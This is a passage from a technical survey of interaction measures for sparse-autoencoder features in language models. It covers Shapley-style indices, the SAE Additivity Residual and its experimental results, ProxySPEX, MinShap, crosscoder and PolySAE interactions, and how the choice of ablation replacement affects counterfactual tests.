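The **Shapley–Taylor index** restores efficiency. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) first fix a maximum set size *k*. A set smaller than *k* gets its difference with no other features present. A set of size *k* gets its average difference over random orders of the features, where the features present in each order are those that come before all of the set's members. This gives smaller backgrounds more weight. In a group of three, C precedes both A and B in a third of the orders, but it would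 precede A and B fused into one player in half of them. The index must also satisfy the interaction distribution axiom, which says that if the readout changes only when every member of some set is present, smaller sets inside it get no credit unless they have size *k*. The name refers to the Taylor series, whose last term also absorbs everything the earlier terms leave out.

Tsai and colleagues built **Faith-Shap** on a different property of the Shapley value. Shapley values are the individual effects whose sum best approximates *g* under two conditions. The sum must be exact for the empty set and the full group, and errors on the other subsets must be given particular weights, which are largest for very small and very large subsets. Faith-Shap adds terms for pairs, or for sets up to any chosen size, and again uses the best-fitting coefficients. They prove that it is the only best-fit index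 that satisfies all four extended axioms.

For the two-feature gates, all three indices give the pair −4, +4 and 0. They come apart when a group contains interactions larger than the maximum set size. Suppose that three features produce a readout of 6 when all are present and 0 otherwise, and that the maximum size is 2:

| Index | Further requirement | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
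| Shapley interaction | Recursive axiom | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley–Taylor | Interaction distribution | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | Best weighted fit | −1 | 3 | 6 |

The Shapley interaction scores add up to two and a half times the group's effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the index for inflating interactions in this way, and for sometimes giving them what looks like the wrong sign. Faith-Shap gives each feature −1, although no feature ever lowers the readout, because its scores are coefficients in a prediction and the negative values make that prediction more accurate. With two of the three features kept, the true readout is 0, while Faith-Shap's scores predict −1 − 1 + 3 = 1 and the Shapley–Taylor scores predict 2. With one feature kept, Faith-Shap is off by 1 and Shapley–Taylor is exact. Overall, Faith-Shap has half the squared error of Shapley–Taylor.

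Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley–Taylor assigns too much to the largest sets and too little to smaller ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues intended this, so that a small set's score would reflect only effects of that size, but they concede that scores for the largest sets it measures also include all larger effects. So Shapley–Taylor is easier to read as a list of contributions, while Faith-Shap is better for predicting what a subset will do. Neither shows that the effect depends on all three features. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that Faith-Shap blurs any interaction larger than the maximum size it scores.

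### The SAE Additivity Residual

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), which Ma and colleagues introduced, describes the whole group with one number. It measures how much of the variation in the readout is unexplained by effects up to a chosen order.

First choose a way of drawing subsets at random. Ma and colleagues mainly keep or remove each feature with equal probability, so every subset is equally likely. Then approximate *g* using effects that involve at most *r* features:

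*a*(*S*) = the sum of *θ*(*B*) over all sets *B* inside *S* with at most *r* members

For *r* = 1, this is a constant plus one number for each feature kept. For *r* = 2, it also includes a number for each pair kept. Among all functions of this form, take the one with the smallest average squared error. Then

SAR*ᵣ* = (average squared error of the best fit) / (variance of *g* over the subsets)

If SAR₁ is 0.05, individual effects explain 95 per cent of the variation. Allowing larger sets can't raise the residual, so SAR₂ is never greater than SAR₁, and the difference between them is the additional share of variation that pairs explain. Rescaling the readout or shifting its zero point doesn't change either value. SAR₁ is zero if the later layers act linearly, apart from a constant, on all the vectors the subsets produce. These vectors cover only a small part of the space, so a SAR₁ of zero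 doesn't show that the layers are linear elsewhere.

In the OR gate, the best first-order fit is 1 plus 2 for each feature kept. It predicts 1, 3, 3 and 5 for the empty set, A, B and the pair, but the true values are 0, 4, 4 and 4. Every prediction is off by 1, so the average squared error is 1. The variance of *g* is 3, so SAR₁ is 1/3. In the AND gate, the best fit is −1 plus 2 for each feature kept, which is also off by 1 everywhere.

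| Gate | Shapley values of A and B | Pairwise difference | Variance of *g* | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 2 and 2 | −4 | 3 | 1/3 |
| AND | 2 and 2 | +4 | 3 | 1/3 |
| ADDER | 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

SAR₁ detects the interaction that the Shapley values miss, but it doesn't give the interaction's sign. Telling whether two features are substitutes or depend on each other therefore still requires the pairwise difference.

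### What the residual contains

Ma and colleagues prove that SAR contains only interactions above the chosen order, provided each feature stays in the subset independently with the same probability *p*. Writing *V* for the variance of *g*, their decomposition theorem is

SAR*ᵣ* = (1/*V*) × the sum, over all sets *B* with more than *r* members, of [*p*(1 − *p*)]^|*B*| × (average Δ(*B*))²

where the average is over random backgrounds drawn from the rest of the group.

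In the proof, a number with mean 0 and variance 1 represents each feature's presence. For *p* = 1/2, this is +1 if the feature is kept and −1 if it is removed. Each set of features is represented by the product of its members' numbers. Because features are kept or removed independently, the products for different sets are uncorrelated. Any response is a weighted sum of these products, so its variance is the sum of the squared weights, excluding the constant term's. The best fit of order *r* includes only the products for sets of up to *r* features, and the squared weights of the remaining products make up the residual. Each weight is the set's average difference, scaled by a power of *p*(1 − *p*).

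For the OR gate, the weights are 1 for A, 1 for B and −4/4 = −1 for the pair. Their squares add up to the variance of 3, and the pair accounts for one third of it. The AND gate has the same weights except that the pair's is +1, so the squared weights are identical for both gates.

Averaging can also hide an interaction between two features. Suppose A and B have a second-order difference of +4 when C is present and −4 when C is absent. The average is 0, so the pair adds nothing to the second-order part. But the third-order difference is 8, so the interaction appears in SAR₂ as one among three features. A small second-order part therefore doesn't show that no two features interact.

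SAR also depends on how many features the experimenter usually keeps. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, SAR₁ rises to 0.6 for the OR gate and falls to about 0.14 for the AND gate. When most features are present, removing one OR member usually does nothing, so individual effects explain little. Removing one AND member usually changes the output, because its partner is usually present, so individual effects explain more. Measuring SAR₁ at two values of *p* can recover some of the information that squaring removes, at least in a pair.

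Ma and colleagues note that Shapley weighting of subsets, unlike independent draws, makes the features' presence correlated, so the variance no longer splits into a separate part for each order of interaction. With uniform draws, the best fit corresponds to an index that Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. This index gives up efficiency, meaning that its scores need not sum to the group's total effect.

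### Ranking subsets

Often, the aim is to find the subset that best preserves or changes a behaviour, which only requires ranking subsets correctly. Ma and colleagues' second theorem bounds the errors in this ranking. For two independently drawn subsets *S* and *T*, the fit makes an ordering error if it predicts a tie or the wrong order, and each error is weighted by the squared difference between *g*(*S*) and *g*(*T*). Averaged over all such pairs and divided by 2*V*, the total ordering error of the best fit of order *r* is at most SAR*ᵣ*.

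If the fit reverses the order of two subsets, its predicted difference between them must be wrong by at least the size of the true difference. Large reversals therefore require large squared errors, which SAR already includes. Small reversals can add little squared error, so SAR can be low even when the fit misorders many subsets with nearly equal readouts.

A high SAR doesn't imply a bad ranking, either. The first-order fit for the OR gate predicts 1, 3, 3 and 5, which correctly ranks the empty set lowest. It also ranks the pair above A and B, although the true readout is 4 for all three. Ties in the true readout have no weight in the ordering error, so the error is 0 even though SAR₁ is 1/3. The bound is exact for an XOR gate, where the readout is 4 when exactly one of the two features is present and 0 otherwise. The best first-order fit is a constant, which can't rank anything, so SAR₁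 and the ordering error both equal 1.

### Measuring fewer subsets

Measuring all 65,536 subsets of the 16 features for every prompt would be far too slow, so Ma and colleagues draw 384 subsets, fit the effects to 256 of them by least squares, and test the fit on the other 128. The first-order fit has 17 coefficients and the pairwise fit has 137. They estimate SAR as the average squared error on the test subsets divided by the variance of those subsets' readouts. The method recovered the correct values on artificial responses built to have a first-order residual of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

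With real prompts, the estimate also includes fitting error, because 256 subsets don't determine the coefficients perfectly. When Ma and colleagues repeated the draw five times for the same prompts, SAR₁ typically varied by about 14 per cent of its average and SAR₂ by 18 per cent. The rank correlation between predicted and measured readouts varied by less than half a per cent. Increasing the fitting set from 224 to 256 subsets changed the second-order residual by about 21 per cent. The method is therefore much better at showing whether pairs improve a ranking than at measuring a residual's exact size. A pairwise fit can do worse on new subsets than a first-order one, although the true SAR₂ can never exceed SAR₁.

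Least squares becomes impractical as the group grows. With 100 features, a pairwise fit has 5,051 coefficients, and a fit that includes all sets of up to five features has about 79 million. Exact calculation isn't a general alternative, because computing the Shapley–Taylor index exactly can be as hard as counting problems that are widely believed to have no efficient solution (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025, *Interaction Tensor SHAP*). The calculation becomes tractable if the response has the form of a tensor train, a chain of small tables that multiply together. A language model's response comes as a set of measurements, so one would first have to find a tensor train that fits them.

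Dhamdhere and colleagues used a simpler shortcut. They selected the features with high individual scores and computed interactions only among those. If the scores are Shapley values, this selection keeps the members of OR and AND gates, since each gets half of the total. It drops the members of an XOR gate because each raises the readout by 4 if it is added first and lowers it by 4 if it is added second, which gives both a Shapley value of 0.

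### ProxySPEX

Sparse methods assume that only a few of the possible interactions matter and search for those. One such method, SPEX, can handle around 1,000 features, but it needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five features among 100. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by a factor of about ten while matching SPEX's accuracy. Their method has four steps:

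1. Draw random subsets, each equally likely, and run the model on every one.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the readout from the subset. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
3. Calculate the trees' interactions exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.
4. Optionally, fit the sizes of these interactions again to the original measurements, if this improves the predictions.

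The search for interactions uses the trees, which take little compute to run, and needs no further runs of the language model. The extracted interactions are the weights from Ma and colleagues' decomposition with *p* = 1/2, apart from some changes of sign. They can therefore be used to calculate an approximate SAR, and Butler and colleagues give formulas for converting them into all the indices described above.

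The savings depend on the interactions being hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction among several features comes with large effects for smaller sets of those features. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so it finds an interaction most easily if one of the features already has an effect on its own. Butler and colleagues checked for this structure on 20 examples each from sentiment analysis and image captioning. They took the largest interactions that SPEX found and removed one feature from each set. More than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest interactions. AND and OR gates are hierarchical because their individual weights are as large as the pair's, while an XOR gate has a weight only for the pair. In simulations with interactions among five features and no smaller effects, the trees did poorly.

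Most of the experiments used words, sentences or image patches as features, but one tested attention heads inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Butler and colleagues took the 96 heads in three consecutive layers, switched off random subsets of them, and scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate. For each of 5,000 subsets, they measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history, which took about two and a half hours in total on one graphics processor. They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep and tested those choices on the remaining 111 questions.

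They repeated this for early, middle and late layers, keeping different numbers of heads. Each time, the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with a sparse additive model and than the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. So interactions can matter when choosing which components to keep, though this evidence comes from one model and one school subject. Accuracy also changes only when the model switches answers, so measuring it can produce interactions even where the heads' effects on the logits are purely additive.

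### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) changes a different part of the Shapley value, replacing a feature's average contribution over all orders with its smallest. The aim is to find redundant features, defined as those that add nothing once all the others are present. A redundant feature can still have a positive average. Suppose one variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third influences the outcome directly. The first variable adds nothing once the third is known, but in the paper's example it has a Shapley value of 1/3, because it contributes when it is added before the other two. Its MinShap value is 0 because it contributes nothing when it is added after the third.

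For this to identify redundant features correctly, Zheng and Raskutti need to assume null monotonicity, which means that a feature that contributes nothing to some set also contributes nothing to any larger set containing it. Under this assumption, they prove that a feature's smallest contribution is zero exactly when its contribution to the full group is zero. Their proof for random orders also assumes that contributions are non-negative, which is often false for a readout such as a logit difference, since some features lower it. Null monotonicity makes the method faster, because once a feature has contributed nothing in one order, there is no need to try orders in which it is added even later.

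An AND pair violates null monotonicity. Adding A to the empty set leaves the readout at 0, so A should also do nothing when B is present, but it then raises the readout from 0 to 4. MinShap takes the smaller of the two contributions and scores both features 0, although removing either from the full pair destroys the behaviour. The assumption holds for the OR gate, where both features also score 0, consistent with removing either one alone having no effect. Only the ADDER's features score above zero.

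Zheng and Raskutti's main application is selecting variables for statistical prediction, where AND gates cause less trouble. In prediction, leaving out B only means not knowing its value, so A is still informative because B may be present. An ablation experiment removes B, so A has no effect. Zheng and Raskutti argue that null monotonicity is still natural for SAE features because the features behave roughly additively, but warn that interactions between features may violate it. Their formal argument requires that any feature that changes the activation vector when kept also contributes to the readout. In the AND gate, A changes the vector by *z*ₐ*d*ₐ whether or not B is present, but this change doesn't affect the later layers' output unless B is present too.

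## How nearly do the effects of features add up in practice?

The effects of features that are already active on a prompt add up quite well in the readout. The main evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who applied the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) to Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. They used one SAE per model, at a layer about two thirds to three quarters of the way through. For each prompt, they measured random subsets of the 16 most active features and fitted the effects to 256 of these subsets, as described earlier.

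They did this for six behaviours. Two of them, indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than, are versions of tasks described earlier. The others are copying a name that the prompt repeats, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun in a biography, and completing factual statements from a dataset called CounterFact. With 1,000 prompts for each model and behaviour, the median first-order residuals (SAR₁) were:

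| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Pronouns | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| CounterFact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| IOI | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Greater-than | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

On a typical prompt, individual effects explained about 92 to 98 per cent of the variation in the readout. They explained less on CounterFact than on copying or verb agreement in all three models. When Ma and colleagues replaced the readout with a linear function of the activation vector, the residual was zero up to rounding error, so the procedure doesn't create interactions of its own.

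A residual this small can still hide a strong interaction. Suppose a group contains one feature that always adds 8 to the readout, along with the earlier OR gate, where either of two features gives the full 4. The first feature contributes 16 to the variance and the OR gate contributes 3, of which 1 is interaction. SAR₁ is therefore 1/19, or about 0.05. This value is typical of the table, yet ablating one feature at a time would miss the OR gate completely.

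### Comparison with rotated features

Nearly additive effects might have little to do with the SAE. If the later layers are close to linear over the range that the subsets cover, any way of dividing up the activation vector will give nearly additive effects. Ma and colleagues tested this by dividing the same 16 contributions into 16 different pieces, using random rotations. Three features are enough to show the idea. Call their contributions A, B and C, and replace them with

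⅔A + ⅔B − ⅓C,  −⅓A + ⅔B + ⅔C,  ⅔A − ⅓B + ⅔C

These pieces still add up to A + B + C and span the same space. But removing the first one takes away two thirds of A and two thirds of B, and adds a third of C.

Ma and colleagues tried eight rotations per prompt on 100 prompts in each of the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The SAE's features had a lower median SAR₁ than the rotated pieces in all 18. The gap was largest for pronouns in Mistral (0.024 compared with 0.141). There was almost no gap for greater-than in Mistral (0.065 compared with 0.066), where the SAE did better than the median rotation on only 54 per cent of prompts.

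Averaged over all subsets, the squared length of the removed vector is the same for the rotated pieces as for the original features, so the rotated pieces don't do worse because removing them disturbs the model more. However, a rotation also changes how evenly the group's contribution is spread over its pieces, which could explain part of the gap. The response to a single feature is always additive, because the feature is either kept or removed and a straight line fits any two points. So if one feature accounts for most of the group's effect, SAR₁ will be low however nonlinear the later layers are. A rotation spreads that feature over all the pieces, and the same nonlinearity then appears as interaction between them. The comparison shows that SAE features are better units than random mixtures of them, but this could be because they represent separate concepts or because a few of them are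 much larger than the rest.

### What pairs add

Ma and colleagues also compared how well the fits rank subsets. They used rank fidelity, their term for the rank correlation between predicted and measured readouts on the test subsets. Rank fidelity averaged 0.9782 with individual effects alone and 0.9959 with pairs added. It improved in all 18 settings, and this held in all 20 random splits into fitting and test subsets.

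Adding pairs improved the decisions someone might make with the fit more than it improved the ranking, which was already very good with the first-order fit. On average, the first-order fit was wrong about 9 per cent of the time on whether a subset would raise or lower the readout relative to the full group. Pairs reduced this to about 5 per cent. When the first-order fit was used to pick the test subset with the highest readout, its choice fell short of the true best by an average of 2.7 per cent of the range, compared with 0.5 per cent with pairs.

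Having more coefficients does not by itself explain the gain from adding pairs. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen sets of three features, the fit ranked subsets less accurately than the pairwise fit in all 18 settings, and less accurately even than individual effects alone. In most settings, pairs accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the residual left by individual effects, but for greater-than in Gemma they accounted for only 28 per cent.

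Estimating the effects of pairs takes many measurements. With 160 fitting subsets, the pairwise fit improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 settings. With 224, it improved the ranking in all 18, but the second-order residual was still falling, from 0.0110 at 224 subsets to 0.0092 at 256.

SAR₁ also depends on the intervention. Keeping each feature with a probability of one half removes eight of the 16 on average, a much larger change than most ablation experiments make. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings. SAR₁ also grew with the size of the group. For greater-than in the smaller Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20.

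A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee additive effects. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B on three behaviours. An SAE's reconstruction error on a prompt's activation vector had little relation to how often the first-order fit got the direction of a change wrong, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. SAR₁ was more strongly related to how often the fit got the direction wrong, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43.

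### Earlier and later layers

The layers in the main experiments turn out to be favourable ones, at least in Llama. The median SAR₁ there was much higher at an early layer, and higher again at a late one:

| Behaviour in Llama-3.1 8B | Layer 8 | Layer 21 (main) | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.200 | 0.045 | 0.256 |
| CounterFact | 0.282 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| IOI | 0.215 | 0.042 | 0.177 |
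| Greater-than | 0.323 | 0.056 | 0.215 |

Ma and colleagues compared SAR₁ at the earliest and latest layers they had sampled for copying, CounterFact and IOI in the three models. It was lower at the latest layer in eight of the nine comparisons, and the exception was copying in Llama. In Mistral, SAR₁ fell from 0.177 to 0.020 for copying and from 0.266 to 0.055 for CounterFact.

This trend would be expected if interactions build up as a change passes through nonlinear layers, since a feature near the end has fewer of them ahead. The residuals of the rotated pieces also fell in eight of nine comparisons, which supports this explanation. At least part of the trend therefore comes from the shorter remaining computation, so the trend does not show that SAEs find better features in later layers. Still, the SAE's features had lower residuals than the rotated pieces in all 33 combinations of model,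 behaviour and layer.

In all nine comparisons, pairs of features explained a larger share of the residual in deeper layers. For IOI in Mistral, the share rose from 34 to 76 per cent. Early features therefore seem to interact more, with a larger share of their interaction involving three or more features at once. Circuits often begin in the early layers, so this is a reason for caution about them. Self-repair can also occur between members of a circuit, but not within these single-layer groups.

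### Combined steering directions

The results were much worse when Ma and colleagues steered a model with several directions at once. The directions came from CorrSteer, an earlier steering method, and were meant to improve Llama-3.1 8B's performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options. Ma and colleagues took 16 of the published directions, each from a different layer, and added random subsets of them at their published strengths. For each of 1,024 subsets, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects. They used half the subsets for fitting and half for testing.

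| | Individual effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated residual | 0.642 | 0.389 |
| Rank fidelity | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Ordering error | 0.144 | 0.061 |

Individual effects predict the ranking of subsets of naturally active features almost perfectly, but they predict poorly which combination of steering directions will work best. Including pairwise effects helps a great deal, but the resulting ranking is still far less accurate than the ranking from individual effects in the earlier experiments.

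It isn't clear which difference between the experiments is responsible. The steering directions are in different layers, so an early one changes the activations that later ones act on. Steering also adds directions that may have been absent, so it can push the model into less typical states. The readout was accuracy, which can itself produce interactions, as in the attention-head experiment described earlier. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 logit and two steering directions each reduce the lead by 0.6. Their effects on the lead add up exactly, but accuracy drops only when both are applied, as in an AND gate.

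The results also varied widely by subject. Adding pairs improved the ranking in 10 of the 14 subjects, most of all in chemistry, from 0.32 to 0.71, but worsened it in law, from 0.51 to 0.42. The estimated residual rose in five subjects when pairs were added, a sign of large fitting error. A smaller run also suggests this, since its first-order residual for 16 directions was 0.78 with 256 fitting subsets, compared with 0.64 with 512.

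### Interaction inside a neuron

SAR treats everything after the intervention as a black box. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead uses a crosscoder to look for interactions inside individual neurons. A crosscoder is like an SAE that reconstructs many layers at once from a single list of feature activations, but each feature has a different decoder direction in each layer.

The paper derives its measure from a proof. The underlying idea is that someone who understands a model should be able to prove a limit on its loss (its average error) with less computation than it takes to run the model on every input. The proof works through the layers one at a time. At each step, the error carried over from the previous layer can grow by at most a fixed factor, and the layer adds a new error of at most

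‖*f*(Σ *zᵢdᵢ*) − Σ *gᵢ*(*zᵢ*)‖ + ‖Σ *gᵢ*(*zᵢ*) − Σ *zᵢd′ᵢ*‖

Here *f* is the layer's computation, *zᵢ* is the activation of feature *i*, and *dᵢ* and *d′ᵢ* are its directions before and after the layer. The function *gᵢ* predicts the layer's output from feature *i* alone. If the output were a sum of separate contributions from the features, a suitable choice of *gᵢ* would make the first term zero. Any error left in that term comes from interaction between features.

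For a feed-forward layer, the paper chooses a very simple prediction. At each neuron and each token, it keeps only the dominant feature, meaning the one that sends the neuron the largest input, and ignores the others. The proof assumes neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ignoring an input can't change a neuron's output by more than the size of that input. If feature *i* is dominant at a neuron, its interaction there with another feature *j* is

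*I*(*i*, *j*) = (size of the neuron's output weights) × |input from *j*| / (a constant for the layer)

This is an upper limit on interaction at the neuron, and the true value can be much lower. Suppose A contributes 3 to a neuron's input and B contributes 1. The neuron outputs 3 for A alone, 1 for B alone and 4 for both, so the pairwise difference is 0. If B contributes −1 instead, the outputs are 3, 0 and 2, and the difference is −1. The measure counts B's input as 1 in both cases. It also ignores the readout, so it can be large at a neuron that has no influence on the answer.

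Most of the experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, with a crosscoder of 1,536 features. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of the total size of the inputs to a neuron. Training with an added penalty on the other features' inputs raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Stronger penalties raised it to 80 per cent with a 20 per cent increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92 per cent with a 25 per cent increase.

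To find out whether the dominant features do the work, the paper removed all the others at every neuron in the second layer. With the ordinary crosscoder, this preserved 10 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers. With a moderate penalty, it preserved 63 per cent. (A different feature can be dominant at each neuron and each token, so many features are still in use.)

The penalty harms the reconstruction more than the reconstruction loss suggests. With the penalty that increased the loss by 20 per cent, the full reconstruction recovered only half as much of the model's performance in the second layer as it did without a penalty. The features remained about as easy to explain, though. A language model that judged from explanations whether each feature fired did about equally well for the crosscoders with and without the penalty.

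The penalty also can't remove interaction that a model's computation depends on. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, each neuron combines a sine and a cosine component, and both are necessary. Reconstruction in this model broke down once the dominant share passed 60 per cent.

As a check, the paper calculated Shapley–Taylor indices for each neuron's output and ablated features according to them. The results were similar, and the penalty moved contributions from pairs to single features. So the easily computed upper limit seems to track interaction at the neurons, though it can overstate the interaction between any particular pair.

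The paper also used the measure to form groups, clustering the 1,536 features by the strength of their interactions in one layer. This produced 73 clusters, including one of 17 features for key objects in a sentence. GPT-4o was then given explanations of up to five features from a cluster and asked to pick another member from five candidates. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

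The clusters are clearly meaningful, but some of the clustering could be due to features having similar directions. Such features send input to the same neurons, so their measured interaction tends to be strong. The strongest interaction in the penalized crosscoder was between a feature for the word "liked" and one for "loved", whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90. Other strongly interacting pairs were less alike, such as a feature for adjectives and one for the opening phrases of a story.

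### Interaction in the decoder

An ordinary SAE has no way to represent interaction when it reconstructs an activation vector, because its decoder only adds up directions. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, changed the decoder so that features can also combine by multiplication:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *zᵢdᵢ* + *λ*₂ Σ *zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ* + *λ*₃ Σ *zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ*

Each pair or triplet of features now has a direction that contributes only when all its members are active. One example is the word "Starbucks", where features for "star" and "coffee" are active together and their product can add something that neither feature represents alone. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have an independent direction. The pairs therefore share a small number of patterns (64 for GPT-2), which adds only about 3 per cent to the number of parameters.

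Across four language models and three types of SAE, the reconstruction error was about the same as for ordinary SAEs. Single features classified texts better, improving F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall) by about 8 points on average. The gain was more than 10 points in GPT-2 but less than 1 point for one type of SAE in Gemma-2-2B.

It is harder to say what the interaction terms have learned. Koromilas and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the strength of a pair's interaction and how often its two features fire together. They compare this with a correlation of 0.82 between joint firing and the covariance of activations in an ordinary SAE, but those two quantities are closely related by definition. The low correlation rules out the possibility that the terms simply record which features occur together, but random weights would also produce a low correlation.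 More direct evidence comes from ratings by GPT-4o-mini of how well 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched a combination of the two features' meanings. About 12 per cent scored above 0.9.

Koromilas and colleagues also tested steering on 27 concepts that each combine two others, such as the Keystone pipeline, which combines "Canada" and "oil". Steering with PolySAE directions raised the intended word in the model's ranking on 71 per cent of prompts, and it worked better than steering with ordinary SAE directions for 21 of the concepts. However, the steering vector was *dᵢ* + *dⱼ* and left out the pair's own direction, *dᵢⱼ*. The test therefore shows that PolySAE learns better individual directions, but not whether the interaction terms have the intended effect on the output.

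These interactions concern how features combine to form the activation vector, whereas SAR concerns what the later layers do with it. Removing A from a PolySAE reconstruction also removes the term it shares with B, and removing B removes the same term. The sum of the separate drops therefore counts the shared term twice, while the joint drop counts it once. If that term affects the readout, SAR₁ will be above zero even when the later layers are linear. So better classification scores don't imply that PolySAE features have more additive effects.

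### The same feature in different contexts

Additivity on one prompt also doesn't show that a feature has the same effect on another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent a feature's effect is by ablating the same feature in up to 64 contexts. For each context, they recorded a vector of the changes in every token's logit, rather than a single readout. They then tested whether a feature's vectors all pointed in about the same direction, stayed within a few dimensions, or scattered. They compared the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, so unlike Ma and colleagues, they left out the SAE's error.

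Hoang and colleagues compared two kinds of features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, in three SAEs. Value-like features carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city belongs to. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. To select the pointer-like features, they looked for those active on at least 90 per cent of the examples in a task.

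Few features in either group had a single consistent direction. Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features had one, and another 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions. Among value-like features with enough data, 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 had one in the three SAEs respectively. Between 14 and 36 per cent of these value-like features had some low-dimensional structure. Many features in both groups met none of the criteria, and the criteria depend on chosen cutoffs, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact counts.

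The result makes sense for pointer-like features. A copying feature should raise the logit of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so its effects must point in different directions. Yet on each prompt, its effect might add perfectly to those of the other active features. Ma and colleagues fitted new effects to every prompt, so their low residuals are compatible with effects that change completely between prompts. Someone who measures 16 features on one prompt can predict what a subset of them will do on that prompt, but may have to measure them again on another.

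A group of features can still matter consistently when its members have no fixed direction. Hoang and colleagues ablated the pointer-like features for each task together and counted how many previously correct answers the model still got right. In one task, the model had to find the label that a prompt had assigned to certain words. Removing nine of these features from one SAE reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. In another SAE, removing 25 pointer-like features reduced accuracy only to 76.5 per cent. Because the features were ablated together, these results show that the groups matter, but not how much of the damage comes from interaction among their members.

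## What should a group be replaced with in a counterfactual test?

A counterfactual test of a group simultaneously sets all its members to their values on another input and compares the readout before and after. Suppose the group is features 700 and 701 from the earlier example, with the prompt "The parents" and the readout "are" minus "is". On "The parent", feature 700's activation is 0.5 instead of 4, and we can suppose feature 701's is 0.2 instead of 3. The experimenter sets both to the lower values and runs the remaining layers. If the readout falls from 3.0 to 1.5, the pair's effect is 1.5. Replacing the whole activation vector would lower the readout by 5.0, to its value of −2.0 on "The parent", so the pair accounts for 30 per cent of the difference in readout between the two prompts.

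The term "group counterfactual" has a different meaning in explainable AI, where *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) uses it for one explanation shared by several similar cases, such as five cows that a model predicts will fall ill.

### What each replacement tests

The replacement doesn't have to come from a closely matched prompt, but a different replacement answers a different question about the same group.

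| Replacement | Values given to the members | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 for every member | What happens if none of these features fires? |
| Mean | Each member's average over a dataset | What happens if the group looks the same on every input? |
| Resampled | Values from a randomly chosen input | Does it matter that the group's values come from this input? |
| Matched input | Values from a prompt that differs in one respect | Does the group carry this particular difference? |

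Zero is a normal value for a single SAE feature, since most features are inactive most of the time, but it may not be normal for a whole group to be zero at once. If five features divide up all the plural nouns between them, every plural noun activates at least one, so setting all five to zero on a plural noun creates a combination that would not normally occur there. Using values from the matched input gives the most specific test, but it leaves unchanged whatever the two prompts share. A feature for nouns in general would therefore have no effect in the "parents" test, even if the model needs it to choose a verb.

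Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts wrong information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of values that never came up in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component was contributing. To separate the two, they search for the constant value that does the least damage. Any constant deletes all the information about the input, so if replacing the component with zero does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing.

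Li and Janson tested this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, replacing one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time. For the median component, the best constant did only 11 per cent as much damage as zero, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as the mean, so most of the damage from these three methods was spoofing. Values from matched prompts were much closer to the best constant, which did 89 per cent as much damage as they did. But when Li and Janson ablated many components together to test whole circuits, even the matched values did far more damage than the best constants.

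Zero and mean ablation can also activate a backup component. *Causal scrubbing* introduces a method that tests explanations of a model by resampling the parts that should not matter. Its appendix gives the example of a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The model normally relies on components 1 and 2, but when component 2 is switched off, it uses component 3 instead. Setting component 2 to zero looks like dropout, so component 3 takes over and component 2 appears irrelevant. Replacing component 2 with its value from another input doesn't trigger this backup, and the model does much worse.

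### Why joint replacement is riskier

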